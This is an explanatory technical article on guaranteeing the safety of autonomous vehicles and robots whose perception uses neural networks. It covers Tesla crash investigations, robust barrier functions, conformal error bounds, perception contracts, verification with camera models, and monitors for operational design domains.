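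NHTSA is particularly interested in whether drivers had a fair chance to intervene, so it asked Tesla what warnings the car gave and whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. A car that pulls away from a stop at 2 m/s² travels 4 m in the first two seconds, and a driver who has just watched it stop correctly has little reason to expect it to move.

The causes of two later crashes are unclear from public reports. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reported that an 82-year-old man died in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was on. This does not establish whether the system missed the stop sign or detected it and kept going. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep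 with Full Self-Driving on, but Digital Trends noted that investigators had not confirmed the system was active.

Much of Tesla's evidence may stay confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the poor-visibility investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one of Tesla's responses has no public version. If Tesla's answers about traffic violations are also kept confidential, outsiders may have to wait for NHTSA's findings or for a recall filing, in which the manufacturer must describe the defect.

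## Guarantees when a neural network estimates the state

A runtime filter can calculate correctly and still let a machine break a limit if it receives a wrong estimate of the machine's state, such as its position, speed or heading. The simple barrier rule *u* ≤ *αd* limits a machine's speed *u* towards a boundary to a constant *α* times its distance *d* from the boundary. Suppose a neural network estimates this distance from camera images and always places the boundary 3 m too far away. With *α* = 0.5 per second, the filter still allows 1.5 m/s when the machine reaches the boundary, and the machine comes to rest almost 3 m beyond it.

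*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies robots that have to keep a leader in view. It explains that a moderate estimation error close to the safety boundary can make an unsafe state look safe. The same error would do no harm 100 m from the boundary.

If engineers know that the estimate *d̂* is never more than *ε* from the true distance, then the true distance is at least *d̂* − *ε*. The filter can use this lower value:

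*u* ≤ *α*(*d̂* − *ε*).

With an estimated distance *d̂* of 20 m to the boundary and an error bound *ε* of 3 m, the highest permitted speed falls from 10 to 8.5 m/s. Once *ε* is as large as *d̂*, the machine may already be at the boundary, so it has to stop.

The margin also reduces the area the machine can use. If the estimate is exact, the machine stops 3 m short of the boundary. If the network estimates the boundary to be 3 m closer than it is, the machine stops 6 m short. A delivery robot with this filter could not reliably reach a door 2 m inside the edge of its permitted area.

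### Measurement-robust barrier functions

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to machines that move in more complicated ways. Let *x* be the true state, *x̂* the estimate, *h* the barrier function and *u* the control action, such as a motor's torque. The barrier function changes at the rate *F*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*, where *F* is the change that happens whatever the controller does and *G* is the effect of each unit of control. An ordinary filter requires this rate to be at least −*αh*(*x*). The robust filter has only the estimate, so it requires

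*F*(*x̂*) + *G*(*x̂*)*u* − *ε*(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃|*u*|) ≥ −*αh*(*x̂*).

The three constants, called Lipschitz constants, limit how much *F*, *αh* and *G* can change when the state changes by one unit. If the estimate is wrong by at most *ε*, then *F* at the true state differs from *F* at the estimated state by at most *εK*₁, and the same reasoning gives the other two terms. Subtracting all three terms makes the action safe for every state within *ε* of the estimate.

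For the machine approaching a boundary, *h* is the distance, *F* is 0 and *G* is −1. Neither *F* nor *G* depends on the distance, so *K*₁ and *K*₃ are zero, while *αh* changes by *α* per metre. The condition becomes −*u* − *εα* ≥ −*αd̂*, which is equivalent to the simple rule.

The third term matters when the effect of an action depends on the state. Suppose a drone flies at an angle towards the edge of its permitted area, and its heading estimate is wrong by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). This error can change its speed towards the edge by up to 0.5 m/s when it flies at 5 m/s, and by up to 2 m/s when it flies at 20 m/s. The filter therefore needs a larger margin for larger actions.

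If *ε* is too large, no action may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues calculate the largest error that the filter can tolerate in each state, which gives engineers a target for the perception system. In their model of learning, part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples from nearby states, so halving it takes four times as many. Engineers should therefore collect the most images where the filter tolerates the least error, instead of spreading them evenly across states.

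The team tested the robust filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. In one test, the sensor always reported a tilt 0.2 below the true value (about 11 degrees, if the unit is radians). In the other, a program trained on 800 labelled images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt from camera images. An ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe range in both tests, while the robust filter, with *ε* set to 0.2, kept it inside.

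The evidence is weaker than the theorem. The program used kernel ridge regression, which is simpler than a neural network. The largest error in the successful camera run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run. The team also estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of sample states, which can miss the steepest point.

The theorem also assumes that each measurement could have come from only one state, which is false for the two streets that look alike.

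### A margin that follows the network's uncertainty

A network that is never wrong by more than 20 cm in clear weather might be wrong by 5 m in fog. A filter with a fixed *ε* of 20 cm would allow dangerous actions there. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) replaces the fixed bound with a margin that widens when the network's uncertainty is high.

Before deployment, one method runs the network on labelled examples, divides each error by a score for the network's uncertainty about that example, and keeps the largest ratio, *φ*. During operation, it computes the score for each new measurement and multiplies it by *φ* to get the margin. If *φ* is 0.04 m per point, a score of 5 gives a margin of 0.2 m and a score of 50 gives 2 m.

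They tried two ways of computing the score. The first, called a deep ensemble, trains five networks from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. The second, SCOD, uses only one network and compares each new input with a stored summary of the training data.

Yun and Azizan tested both in a simulation of a small race car with a laser scanner. The network was trained to locate circular obstacles with a radius of 10 to 50 cm, then tested on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

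| Filter | Obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Familiar circles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | New shapes | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, SCOD | New shapes | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive, deep ensemble | New shapes | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The two adaptive filters differ mainly in how much their scores rise on new shapes. SCOD's average score rose by a factor of about 2.5, which widens the distance margin from roughly 16 to 40 cm. The ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more, widening the margin from about 18 cm to nearly 2 m. With a margin that wide, the car often could not get past the obstacle.

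In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera. Its network was trained on spheres in high-contrast scenes and tested on a cube in something like dense fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs when it used the ordinary filter, but never when it used either of the adaptive filters.

These are large improvements, but Yun and Azizan compared their filters only with a filter that had no margin. A fixed 40 cm margin might also have prevented the race car's collisions, so the results do not show how much the adaptation contributed.

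The margins were also often too small. With SCOD, the car's true distance from the obstacle was within the calculated range in only about 21% of time steps. The robust filter's guarantee holds only if the error stays inside the margin, so it did not apply to most of these runs, even though none ended in a collision. The errors may often have been harmless, for example by making the obstacle seem closer than it was.

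Performance also depended heavily on the cutoff for discarding examples. A single example with a low uncertainty score and a moderate error can make *φ* very large, so Yun and Azizan discard examples whose scores are far from the average. The car with SCOD reached its goal in 96% of runs when the cutoff was one standard deviation from the average, but in 28% when it was five. A designer who has not yet seen the unfamiliar obstacles would have trouble choosing between these cutoffs.

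The method can help only if the score rises when the network is wrong. If the network misplaces an obstacle and its score stays low, the margin stays narrow.

### Error bounds from labelled examples

Conformal prediction gives an error bound that holds with a stated probability. Engineers run the network on labelled examples it has not trained on, called calibration data, and sort the errors by size. With 999 examples and a target of 95%, they take the 950th smallest error as the bound. If that error is 1.2 m, a new estimate will be within 1.2 m of the truth with at least 95% probability.

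If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 950 smallest. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, so engineers do not need the bell curve that the Ford team assumed for its localisation requirements.

The 95% is an average over all images. If 90% of the images are taken in daytime, the bound could hold for 99% of the daytime images and only 59% of the night images, and the average would still be 95%. Engineers can calculate separate bounds for day and night, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction, but they need enough examples of each.

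A controller also uses many estimates in a row, so small risks accumulate, as they do with the chance constraint. Suppose a trip uses 100 estimates, and the error bounds must all hold with 95% probability. If engineers guarantee this by adding up the risks, each bound must hold with 99.95% probability, which requires at least 1,999 calibration examples and usually makes the bound much wider. They can get a tighter bound by treating each recorded trip as one example and calibrating on all its errors together.

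Errors also depend on where the machine is. A camera's distance error might be 6 m at a range of 60 m but 1 m at 10 m. With a single bound of 6 m, the machine would have to stop well short of the boundary, but a bound that shrinks as the machine approaches would let it get close. According to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), perception errors often vary more with the state than with time, so bounds that depend on the state can be tighter overall.

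The weakest assumption is that new data come from the same source as the calibration data. If engineers collect their 999 images in summer, the argument about ranks doesn't cover a new image from a snowstorm, whose error could easily be the largest of the 1,000. Yun and Azizan used their worst-case ratio instead of a conformal bound because they wanted a margin for conditions missing from the calibration data.

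Adding a filter can break the assumption even if the weather never changes. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers usually collect calibration data before they add the filter. The filter then changes the machine's actions, so the machine goes to different places and its camera captures different images. They suggest collecting new data with the filter on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

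### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true state, the range of estimates that the perception system may produce. For an aircraft 1,000 m from the runway, it might allow the estimated height to be wrong by up to 10 m. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give two conditions for a valid contract:

1. Conformance: the perception system's estimates always fall within the allowed range.
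2. Correctness: the aircraft meets its safety requirement for any estimates within that range.

Engineers can prove the second condition mathematically, because it involves only the range, the controller and the aircraft's motion, but they can only test the first. Li and colleagues use a standard statistical bound for this test. If 99% of 10,000 random samples fall within the range, engineers can be 99% confident that the true share is at least 97.5%. They would need about 2.3 million samples to bring that lower bound within 0.1 percentage points of the measured share. The samples must come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

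The team applied the method to a prototype that lands an aircraft by camera, starting 2,300 m from the touchdown area, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. If a contract is too loose to prove safety, their algorithm narrows the range of lighting conditions or starting positions and tries again. It stops when it finds either a set of conditions for which the proof works or an example of a failure. A sun low on the horizon was one of the conditions that could make the system unsafe.

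A manufacturer can use this output to exclude a low sun from the operational design domain, but the aircraft must then detect when the sun is too low.

A contract starts from the true state, which is unavailable while the machine is operating. The program in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead starts from the network's estimate, computes which true states could have produced it, and passes the riskiest of them to the controller. If a car ahead could be anywhere from 18 to 25 m away, the controller brakes as if it were 18 m away.

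They tested this in a driving simulator with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two neural networks estimating the lane and the distance, it was unsafe in 45, including every scenario with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and in those 33 the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

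In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set of possible states. The team learned these sets from about 5,000 examples, and in a separate test the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten images a second, a miss rate of 8.8% means almost one miss every second. The proof requires that there be no misses, so it did not cover these 12 scenarios. The results are better read as a successful experiment than as a guarantee.

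Choosing the riskiest state also assumes that an action that is safe in that state is safe in all the others. This is reasonable for braking, but it fails for steering if the set includes one state near the left edge of the lane and another near the right edge, because steering away from the edge in one state would bring the car closer to the edge in the other. The two states have no acceptable action in common, as with the motorway and the slip road.

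### Proofs with a model of the camera

Some researchers try to prove that the whole system is safe, from the image to the machine's movement. This requires a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce, which nobody can write for a real camera. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, considered such a proof intractable for natural images and instead searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make a camera-guided aircraft fail while taxiing. Finding no failures in such a search would not prove that there are none.

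A year later, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) described a way round the problem for the same taxiing task. The method replaced the camera with a second neural network, trained to generate realistic images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and some random numbers. Joining this network to the controller gave one larger network with only a few inputs, which existing tools could analyse.

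The analysis divides the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a program calculates bounds on the images the artificial camera could produce, then on the controller's actions and the aircraft's next positions. It then repeats the calculation from those positions, step by step. If the calculated positions never leave the permitted area, the aircraft is safe wherever in that cell it starts.

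To make the proof possible, the researchers had to simplify the images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels and the verified system used grey ones with 8 by 16, which reduces each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The researchers also replaced the original image generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The proof therefore covers an approximation of a generator that itself approximates a camera, at a resolution too low to show a taxiway sign.

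*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improved both the artificial camera and the analysis. The older generators varied the image using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of those numbers did not correspond to any particular conditions. The new model uses physical quantities such as the lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of light levels, which a manufacturer could include in its design conditions.

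On an emergency braking task with grey images, an earlier method left 38% of the possible states undecided. The new analysis decided all of them, using the older type of generator. With colour images and the new camera model, it decided more than 80%. These figures include both the cells that the analysis proved safe and those in which it found a failure.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for a real system only to the extent that the camera model is accurate. They trained the model on simulated images, so it can differ from a real camera wherever the simulator does. If a wet road reflects headlights in a way the model never produces, the proof does not cover the resulting image.

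Research on camera-based landing has a similar weakness. Researchers have verified some of the networks that find the runway's key points in an image. But *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that studies of complete landing systems typically rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe the intended operating conditions in detail.

### When the error is a wrong category

The margins described so far work because distance errors can be small. Speed limits come in fixed steps, so a network that reads a 30 sign as 50 is immediately wrong by 20 km/h. A margin of 20 km/h would cover this mistake, but the car would then have to treat every 50 as a 30 and every 30 as a 10. To cover a 30 read as 80, the margin would have to be 50 km/h, and the car could not move at all after reading a 50 sign.

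The limit stored in a map also jumps at the edge of a zone, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there. If the position error is at most *ε*, the car can look up every limit within *ε* of its estimated position and obey the lowest. With an *ε* of 10 m, a car approaching a 30 km/h zone slows down at most 20 m early.

Localisation errors can also jump, for example when a car matches its surroundings to the wrong road. Similarly, a network could estimate an aircraft's position precisely, but relative to the wrong one of two parallel runways.

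| Error | Does a small margin cover it? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary placed 3 m too far away | Yes | Subtract 3 m from the distance |
| Position wrong by 10 m near the edge of a zone | Yes | Obey the lowest limit within 10 m |
| Wrong one of two parallel roads | No | Keep both roads as possibilities |
| 50 read for 30 | No | Keep both limits as possibilities |
| Sign never detected | No | Use a map or other evidence |

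Conformal prediction can provide the list of possibilities. A network that classifies signs usually gives each speed limit a probability. Engineers run it on 999 labelled signs and record the probability it gives the correct limit for each sign. For 99% coverage, they use the tenth lowest probability as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.08, the system keeps every limit with a probability of at least 0.08. A sign that gets 0.55 for 50, 0.40 for 30 and 0.05 for 80 produces the set {30, 50}, and the car drives at 30.

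Scarbro and colleagues used such sets in a shield for the taxiing task. A small wheeled robot in a simulator stood in for the aircraft, and a network sorted its camera images into 15 possible states, which combined five sideways positions with three headings. The shield allowed an action (left, right or straight) only if it was acceptable in every state in the set.

They tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage led to fewer failures but larger sets, so the robot more often had no permitted action. Compared with a shield that used only the network's single best answer, the robot completed more runs at 95% but fewer at the two higher levels, because it got stuck so often.

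The team calculated these results from a statistical model in which the network's errors at successive steps are independent given the robot's true state. On a real taxiway, glare could cause the same error in many images in a row, so the true failure rate might be higher.

Obeying the strictest rule that might apply works better for speed limits on city streets than for taxiing, because the car always has a permitted action. On a motorway, it has the same drawback as using the lower of the map's and the camera's limits.

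The method cannot make up for a network that is confidently wrong. Suppose the network gives the correct limit almost no probability on 2% of signs. To reach 99% coverage, the threshold must then fall almost to zero, so the sets will contain nearly every limit. The car would have to drive at the lowest limit in the set after almost every sign, much as it did under a very strict chance constraint.

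Overall coverage of 99% can also hide poor coverage of one speed limit. If 100 of 1,000 signs show 30, all ten permitted misses could be among them, and the system would then miss 10% of the signs for that limit. Calibrating each limit separately solves this, but needs at least 99 examples of each for 99% coverage. It makes sense to start with the lower limits, because missing a 30 is more dangerous than missing an 80.

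None of this helps when a van hides the sign, because there is no picture to classify. Engineers could instead calibrate on whole streets, checking whether the system's set contained the actual limit shortly after the corner on each one. The calibration data would then include hidden signs, and "no sign detected" would have its own set of possible limits. If too many calibration streets had hidden 30 signs, that set would have to include 30, and the car would slow down whenever it found no sign. Otherwise the set could contain only 50, and a car with no map would still speed past the same hidden sign every day.

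## Detecting that the system has left the conditions it was designed for

Error bounds and proofs hold only under the conditions their designers assumed, so an automated vehicle also needs a monitor, a component that checks the system during operation and signals when something is outside the operational design domain. A monitor can check only what the domain states precisely. A rule such as "no heavy rain" must specify how much rain is heavy and how the car will measure it.

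The standard ISO 34503 provides a common list of conditions for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes the list's three main groups as scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Each group divides into narrower attributes, and the manufacturer sets bounds on those that matter. When the vehicle reaches a bound, the standard requires it to hand over to a person who is ready to drive or to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring it to a minimal risk condition.

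*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives examples of such attributes for automated valet parking.

| Attribute | Unit | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | cm per hour | Light below 0.25, moderate up to 0.77, heavy above |
| Fog | Visibility in metres | Five grades, the thickest below 60 |
| Snow | Visibility in kilometres | Light above 1, moderate down to 0.5, heavy below |
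| Own speed | km/h | Low below 31, medium up to 60, high above |

A manufacturer could specify limits such as rain below 0.25 cm per hour, visibility above 244 m and speed below 31 km/h, and a monitor could compare each measurement with its limit several times a second.

Setting a separate bound for each condition is often too crude, because a speed that is safe on a clear day may not be safe in fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore use simulated drives to learn combined bounds. An engineer still has to check the results, because two of the rules in their example contradict each other. When a car is driving at 60 km/h in light rain, with the same light and fog, one rule puts it outside its domain because it exceeds 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside.

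### Conditions in the world and in the image

A vehicle can be within all its bounds while its network receives images unlike any it was trained on. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, using a drone in place of an air taxi and a network that had to detect people on the landing site. The drone could fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s, but the team limited the network's domain to heights of 20 to 50 m and speeds of up to 10 m/s, because people look smaller from higher up and fast flight blurs the image. One monitor checked height, speed, camera angle and a geofence.

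A second monitor compared the brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) of the camera images with those of the training images. On the last of twelve flights, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens, which blurred the images. Only a check on the images could detect this, because the drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with its camera pointing straight down, all within the domain.

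The opposite can also happen, as these examples for a car show.

| | Image resembles the training data | Image does not |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions within the domain | Clear day, clean lens | Clear day, mud on the lens |
| Conditions outside the domain | A street just beyond the permitted area that looks like those inside | A snowstorm, for a car designed for dry roads |

Engineers call an input out of distribution if it comes from a different source or set of conditions than the training data. Such inputs don't always cause errors, and errors also occur on familiar inputs. A network may read one sign correctly in unfamiliar light and misread another on an ordinary day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between monitors that check operating conditions, those that check whether the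 input is familiar, and those that look for signs of error in the network's calculations.

Training data can also include conditions the system was not designed for. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images for a runway detector against the flight positions in its design domain, and only 64% were inside. A monitor that learned from all these images which conditions were familiar would have accepted many images from outside the domain, so the team removed the images that fell outside it.

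### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

The conditions monitor checked that the aircraft was in a cone-shaped region in front of the runway, no more than 3 nautical miles away and 4 degrees to either side, and that it was not tilted too far. The familiarity monitor used the same four image properties as the drone's familiarity monitor and rejected images with extreme values. The third monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer when the network located runways correctly during training, then rejected any result whose values fell outside that range.

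The test was strict because the network's box around the runway had to match the true one closely. The table gives percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's calculations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

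Together the monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors in about 8.2% of all images, not much less than the monitors' 9.7%. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of images without monitors.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the conditions monitor, because it should reject images from outside the cone even when the network gets them right. The monitor of the network's calculations was the most selective, with errors in about 38% of the images it rejected.

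The team then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images but left the flight data unchanged, so the conditions monitor could not detect the difference. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The familiarity monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of the network's calculations caught errors in only 5%. But with a medium blur like frosted glass, the network failed on 39% of images and the familiarity monitor caught errors in only 6%, presumably because this blur changes the four properties much less.

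The familiarity monitor could also reject far too many images. In medium fog, the network was still right about 74% of images, yet the monitor rejected 79% of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

### Conditions that no instrument measures

A car can measure rain with a simple sensor, but no simple instrument can detect worn lane markings or a sign that is hard to read. Training a separate network for each such condition would take a lot of work. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tried vision-language models instead. These general-purpose networks take an image and written instructions, so an engineer can add a condition by describing it.

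The team extended the ISO 34503 list to 232 conditions and collected ten images of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the labelled condition in 40% of images when given a plain list. Its score rose to 73% when the researchers divided the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for road markings, and prompted each to reason step by step. Instructing the model to reassess its answers gave only 36%. With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 73%, while the smaller Molmo-72B scored 45%.

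Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car to rely on by itself. The images were also relatively easy, since most were taken in daylight and the team had chosen them to show the condition clearly. Each image had only one label, even if it showed several conditions, so the team could not count false alarms. On a second set of images, with fewer and more common categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled objects, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98% of the objects, but only 71% of its detections were correct.

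All four models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The computation required is another obstacle to using them in a moving car, because the best method needed more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions for each picture and sent the picture to the model five times. The team thinks the models are more immediately useful for checking a route before any car drives it, when a person can review the results.

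### A domain drawn from recorded data

Engineers may not know where the bounds should be, especially when many conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive them from records of past operation. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, gets a score that is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. For a new state *x*, the method combines the scores *α*ᵢ(*x*) from all the recorded states into

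*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*))…(1 − *α*ₙ(*x*)).

If two nearby records each give 0.6, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The state is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the engineers calibrate on records set aside for this. They can also supply states that must be outside, and the method narrows the influence of nearby records until those states score low enough.

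The new method can exclude gaps in the data that a simpler boundary would enclose. In one test, the team left out a region of states that an aircraft collision-avoidance system could encounter. The tightest convex shape around the remaining records, like a rubber band stretched around them, wrongly included 55% of test points from the missing region. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% after the team supplied points from that region as counterexamples.

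In a larger test with a known domain, more than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the domain for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part, even though the team had set the threshold to exclude about 10% of states like those in the records. The records did not cover large parts of the domain, so a monitor based on them would raise many false alarms there.

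Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If the recorded drivers often tailgated, tailgating would be inside the domain.

### A monitor needs a domain too

Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their method partly because a learned detector "would itself require another ODD" (operational design domain). A learned system is reliable only in certain conditions, so it needs a monitor to detect when it has left them. If the monitor is also learned, it needs its own monitor for the same reason, and so on.

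The problem is already serious with one monitor, because the same event can take both the system and its monitor outside the conditions they were designed for. A monitor that learned to recognise snow from daytime pictures may report a clear road at night, just when the driving network is also performing poorly because of the snow. This happened in the runway tests, where the noise that ruined the network's results also made the monitor of its calculations almost useless.

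A monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks and so work in a wider range of conditions. For example, average brightness is easy to calculate for any image, including one the driving network cannot interpret. The regress stops if the monitor works wherever the vehicle might end up. However, a simple monitor detects only changes in what it measures, as the frosted-glass blur showed.

Fixed rules are another way to stop the regress. An engineer can prove that a program raises an alarm whenever the height it receives is above 50 m, but the program must still receive the right height. Torens and colleagues calculated the height by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the altitude given by satellite positioning. If the map places the ground 10 m too high, a drone at 55 m appears to be at 45 m, and the program raises no alarm.

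Engineers can often establish an instrument's limits by physics and testing. A thermometer that works from −40 to 85 °C covers almost any weather a car will meet, so it does not need a second monitor to check that it is within its range. Fixed rules can therefore monitor temperature, speed and height without a further monitor to check them. Recognising worn road markings or an unusual work zone usually requires a learned system, which needs a monitor of its own.

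A third approach is to compare different sensors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the objects one network finds using a camera with those another finds using lidar. It checks only the area the vehicle is about to enter, and raises an alarm if the two lists differ too much. The team tested it on a model car in a laboratory, which shows that the idea can work but not how often it would fail on a road. Both networks are learned, and if heavy rain hides the same pedestrian from both, neither list will include the pedestrian and the comparison will not reveal the error. When the lists differ, the comparison alone does not show which network is right.

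There is also a mathematical limit on what any monitor can detect from its inputs. Let *q* be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs when the vehicle is inside its domain and when it is outside. A monitor raises an alarm for some set of inputs, so

P(alarm | outside) ≤ P(alarm | inside) + *q*.

*q* is zero for the two streets that look alike, but the limit also applies when the inputs differ somewhat. If *q* is 0.3 and the false alarm rate is 1%, no monitor can have a detection rate above 31%.

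Engineers can measure a monitor's false alarm rate by driving in ordinary conditions, but they can't measure its detection rate for conditions that nobody has thought of or recorded. Any detection rate reported for unfamiliar input therefore applies only to the unfamiliar input in the test. Monitors are still useful, but nobody will know how well they detect some departures from the design conditions.

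### How often an alarm is right

Even a monitor with a known and impressive detection rate can be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose a car spends 1 minute in 1,000 outside its domain. Its monitor detects 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
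| Inside the domain | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Suppose a car is outside the conditions it was designed for in 0.1% of checks, and its monitor detects 95% of these cases but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, the monitor would raise 1,094 alarms, and only 95 of them, or about 9%, would be correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. The monitor is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability that the car is outside those conditions from 0.1% to 9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.005%.

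The designer could require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would catch 90% of the exits, and 90% of the double alarms would be correct. But the errors may not be independent, because a low sun that causes one false alarm will probably still be there at the next check. Taking the general conditions into account may be more useful. On a winter night when the car is outside its domain for 1 minute in 10, 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

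### After an alarm

If 10 out of 11 alarms are false, a car that stops for every alarm will usually stop needlessly. Ünal and colleagues point out that a needless fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard. As in the flooded-road comparison, a 9% chance that the alarm is right justifies stopping only if continuing outside the domain is more than 11 times as dangerous as stopping. The ratio may well be that high on an empty street at night, but not in the middle lane of a busy motorway.

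Slowing down is often a better first response, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, propose a monitor that uses rain intensity to estimate how far the lidar can detect objects, then limits the car to a speed at which it can stop within that distance. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 3 m/s², a car that can detect objects 100 m away can drive at up to 83 km/h. If rain halves the range, the maximum falls to 57 km/h. The monitor also lowers the maximum when the tyres might lose contact with the wet road. This works when the monitor can identify what has changed, but a general warning that the image looks unfamiliar doesn't indicate a safe speed.

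The score that Christensen and colleagues calculate falls as the car moves away from recorded conditions, so a designer could have the car slow down at one value and prepare to stop at a lower one.

A Level 3 car hands over to its driver, which avoids the stop if a person can drive in the new conditions. A Level 4 car may call a remote operator instead, but Brettin and colleagues describe how this can fail. Suppose the radio link fails while an operator is guiding a car through a construction site outside its domain. The operator can no longer drive the car, and nobody has shown that the driving system can stop it safely there.

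They therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator, using a separate system designed for this. That system must work in places where the normal driving system does not, so it needs its own, wider operating domain. It may be possible to build because stopping safely is simpler than driving through the whole construction site.

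Braking in a straight line is not enough. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked with another vehicle behind it. They found that this could be unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre only counts as minimising risk if the vehicle takes its surroundings into account. Even if it does, the safest available stop may carry more risk than society would accept. Aslam and colleagues add that a safe stop may not be available immediately at motorway speed, so the car must be able to keep driving for a while after a fault.

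### Exits that no monitor detects

If no monitor detects that the system has left its design conditions, none of these responses begins. In the worked example, this happens in only 5 minutes out of 100,000. But a car whose monitor never detects black ice will drive onto it at normal speed every time. Manufacturers of Level 2 systems must document the boundaries their systems cannot detect, but they can document only the ones they know about.

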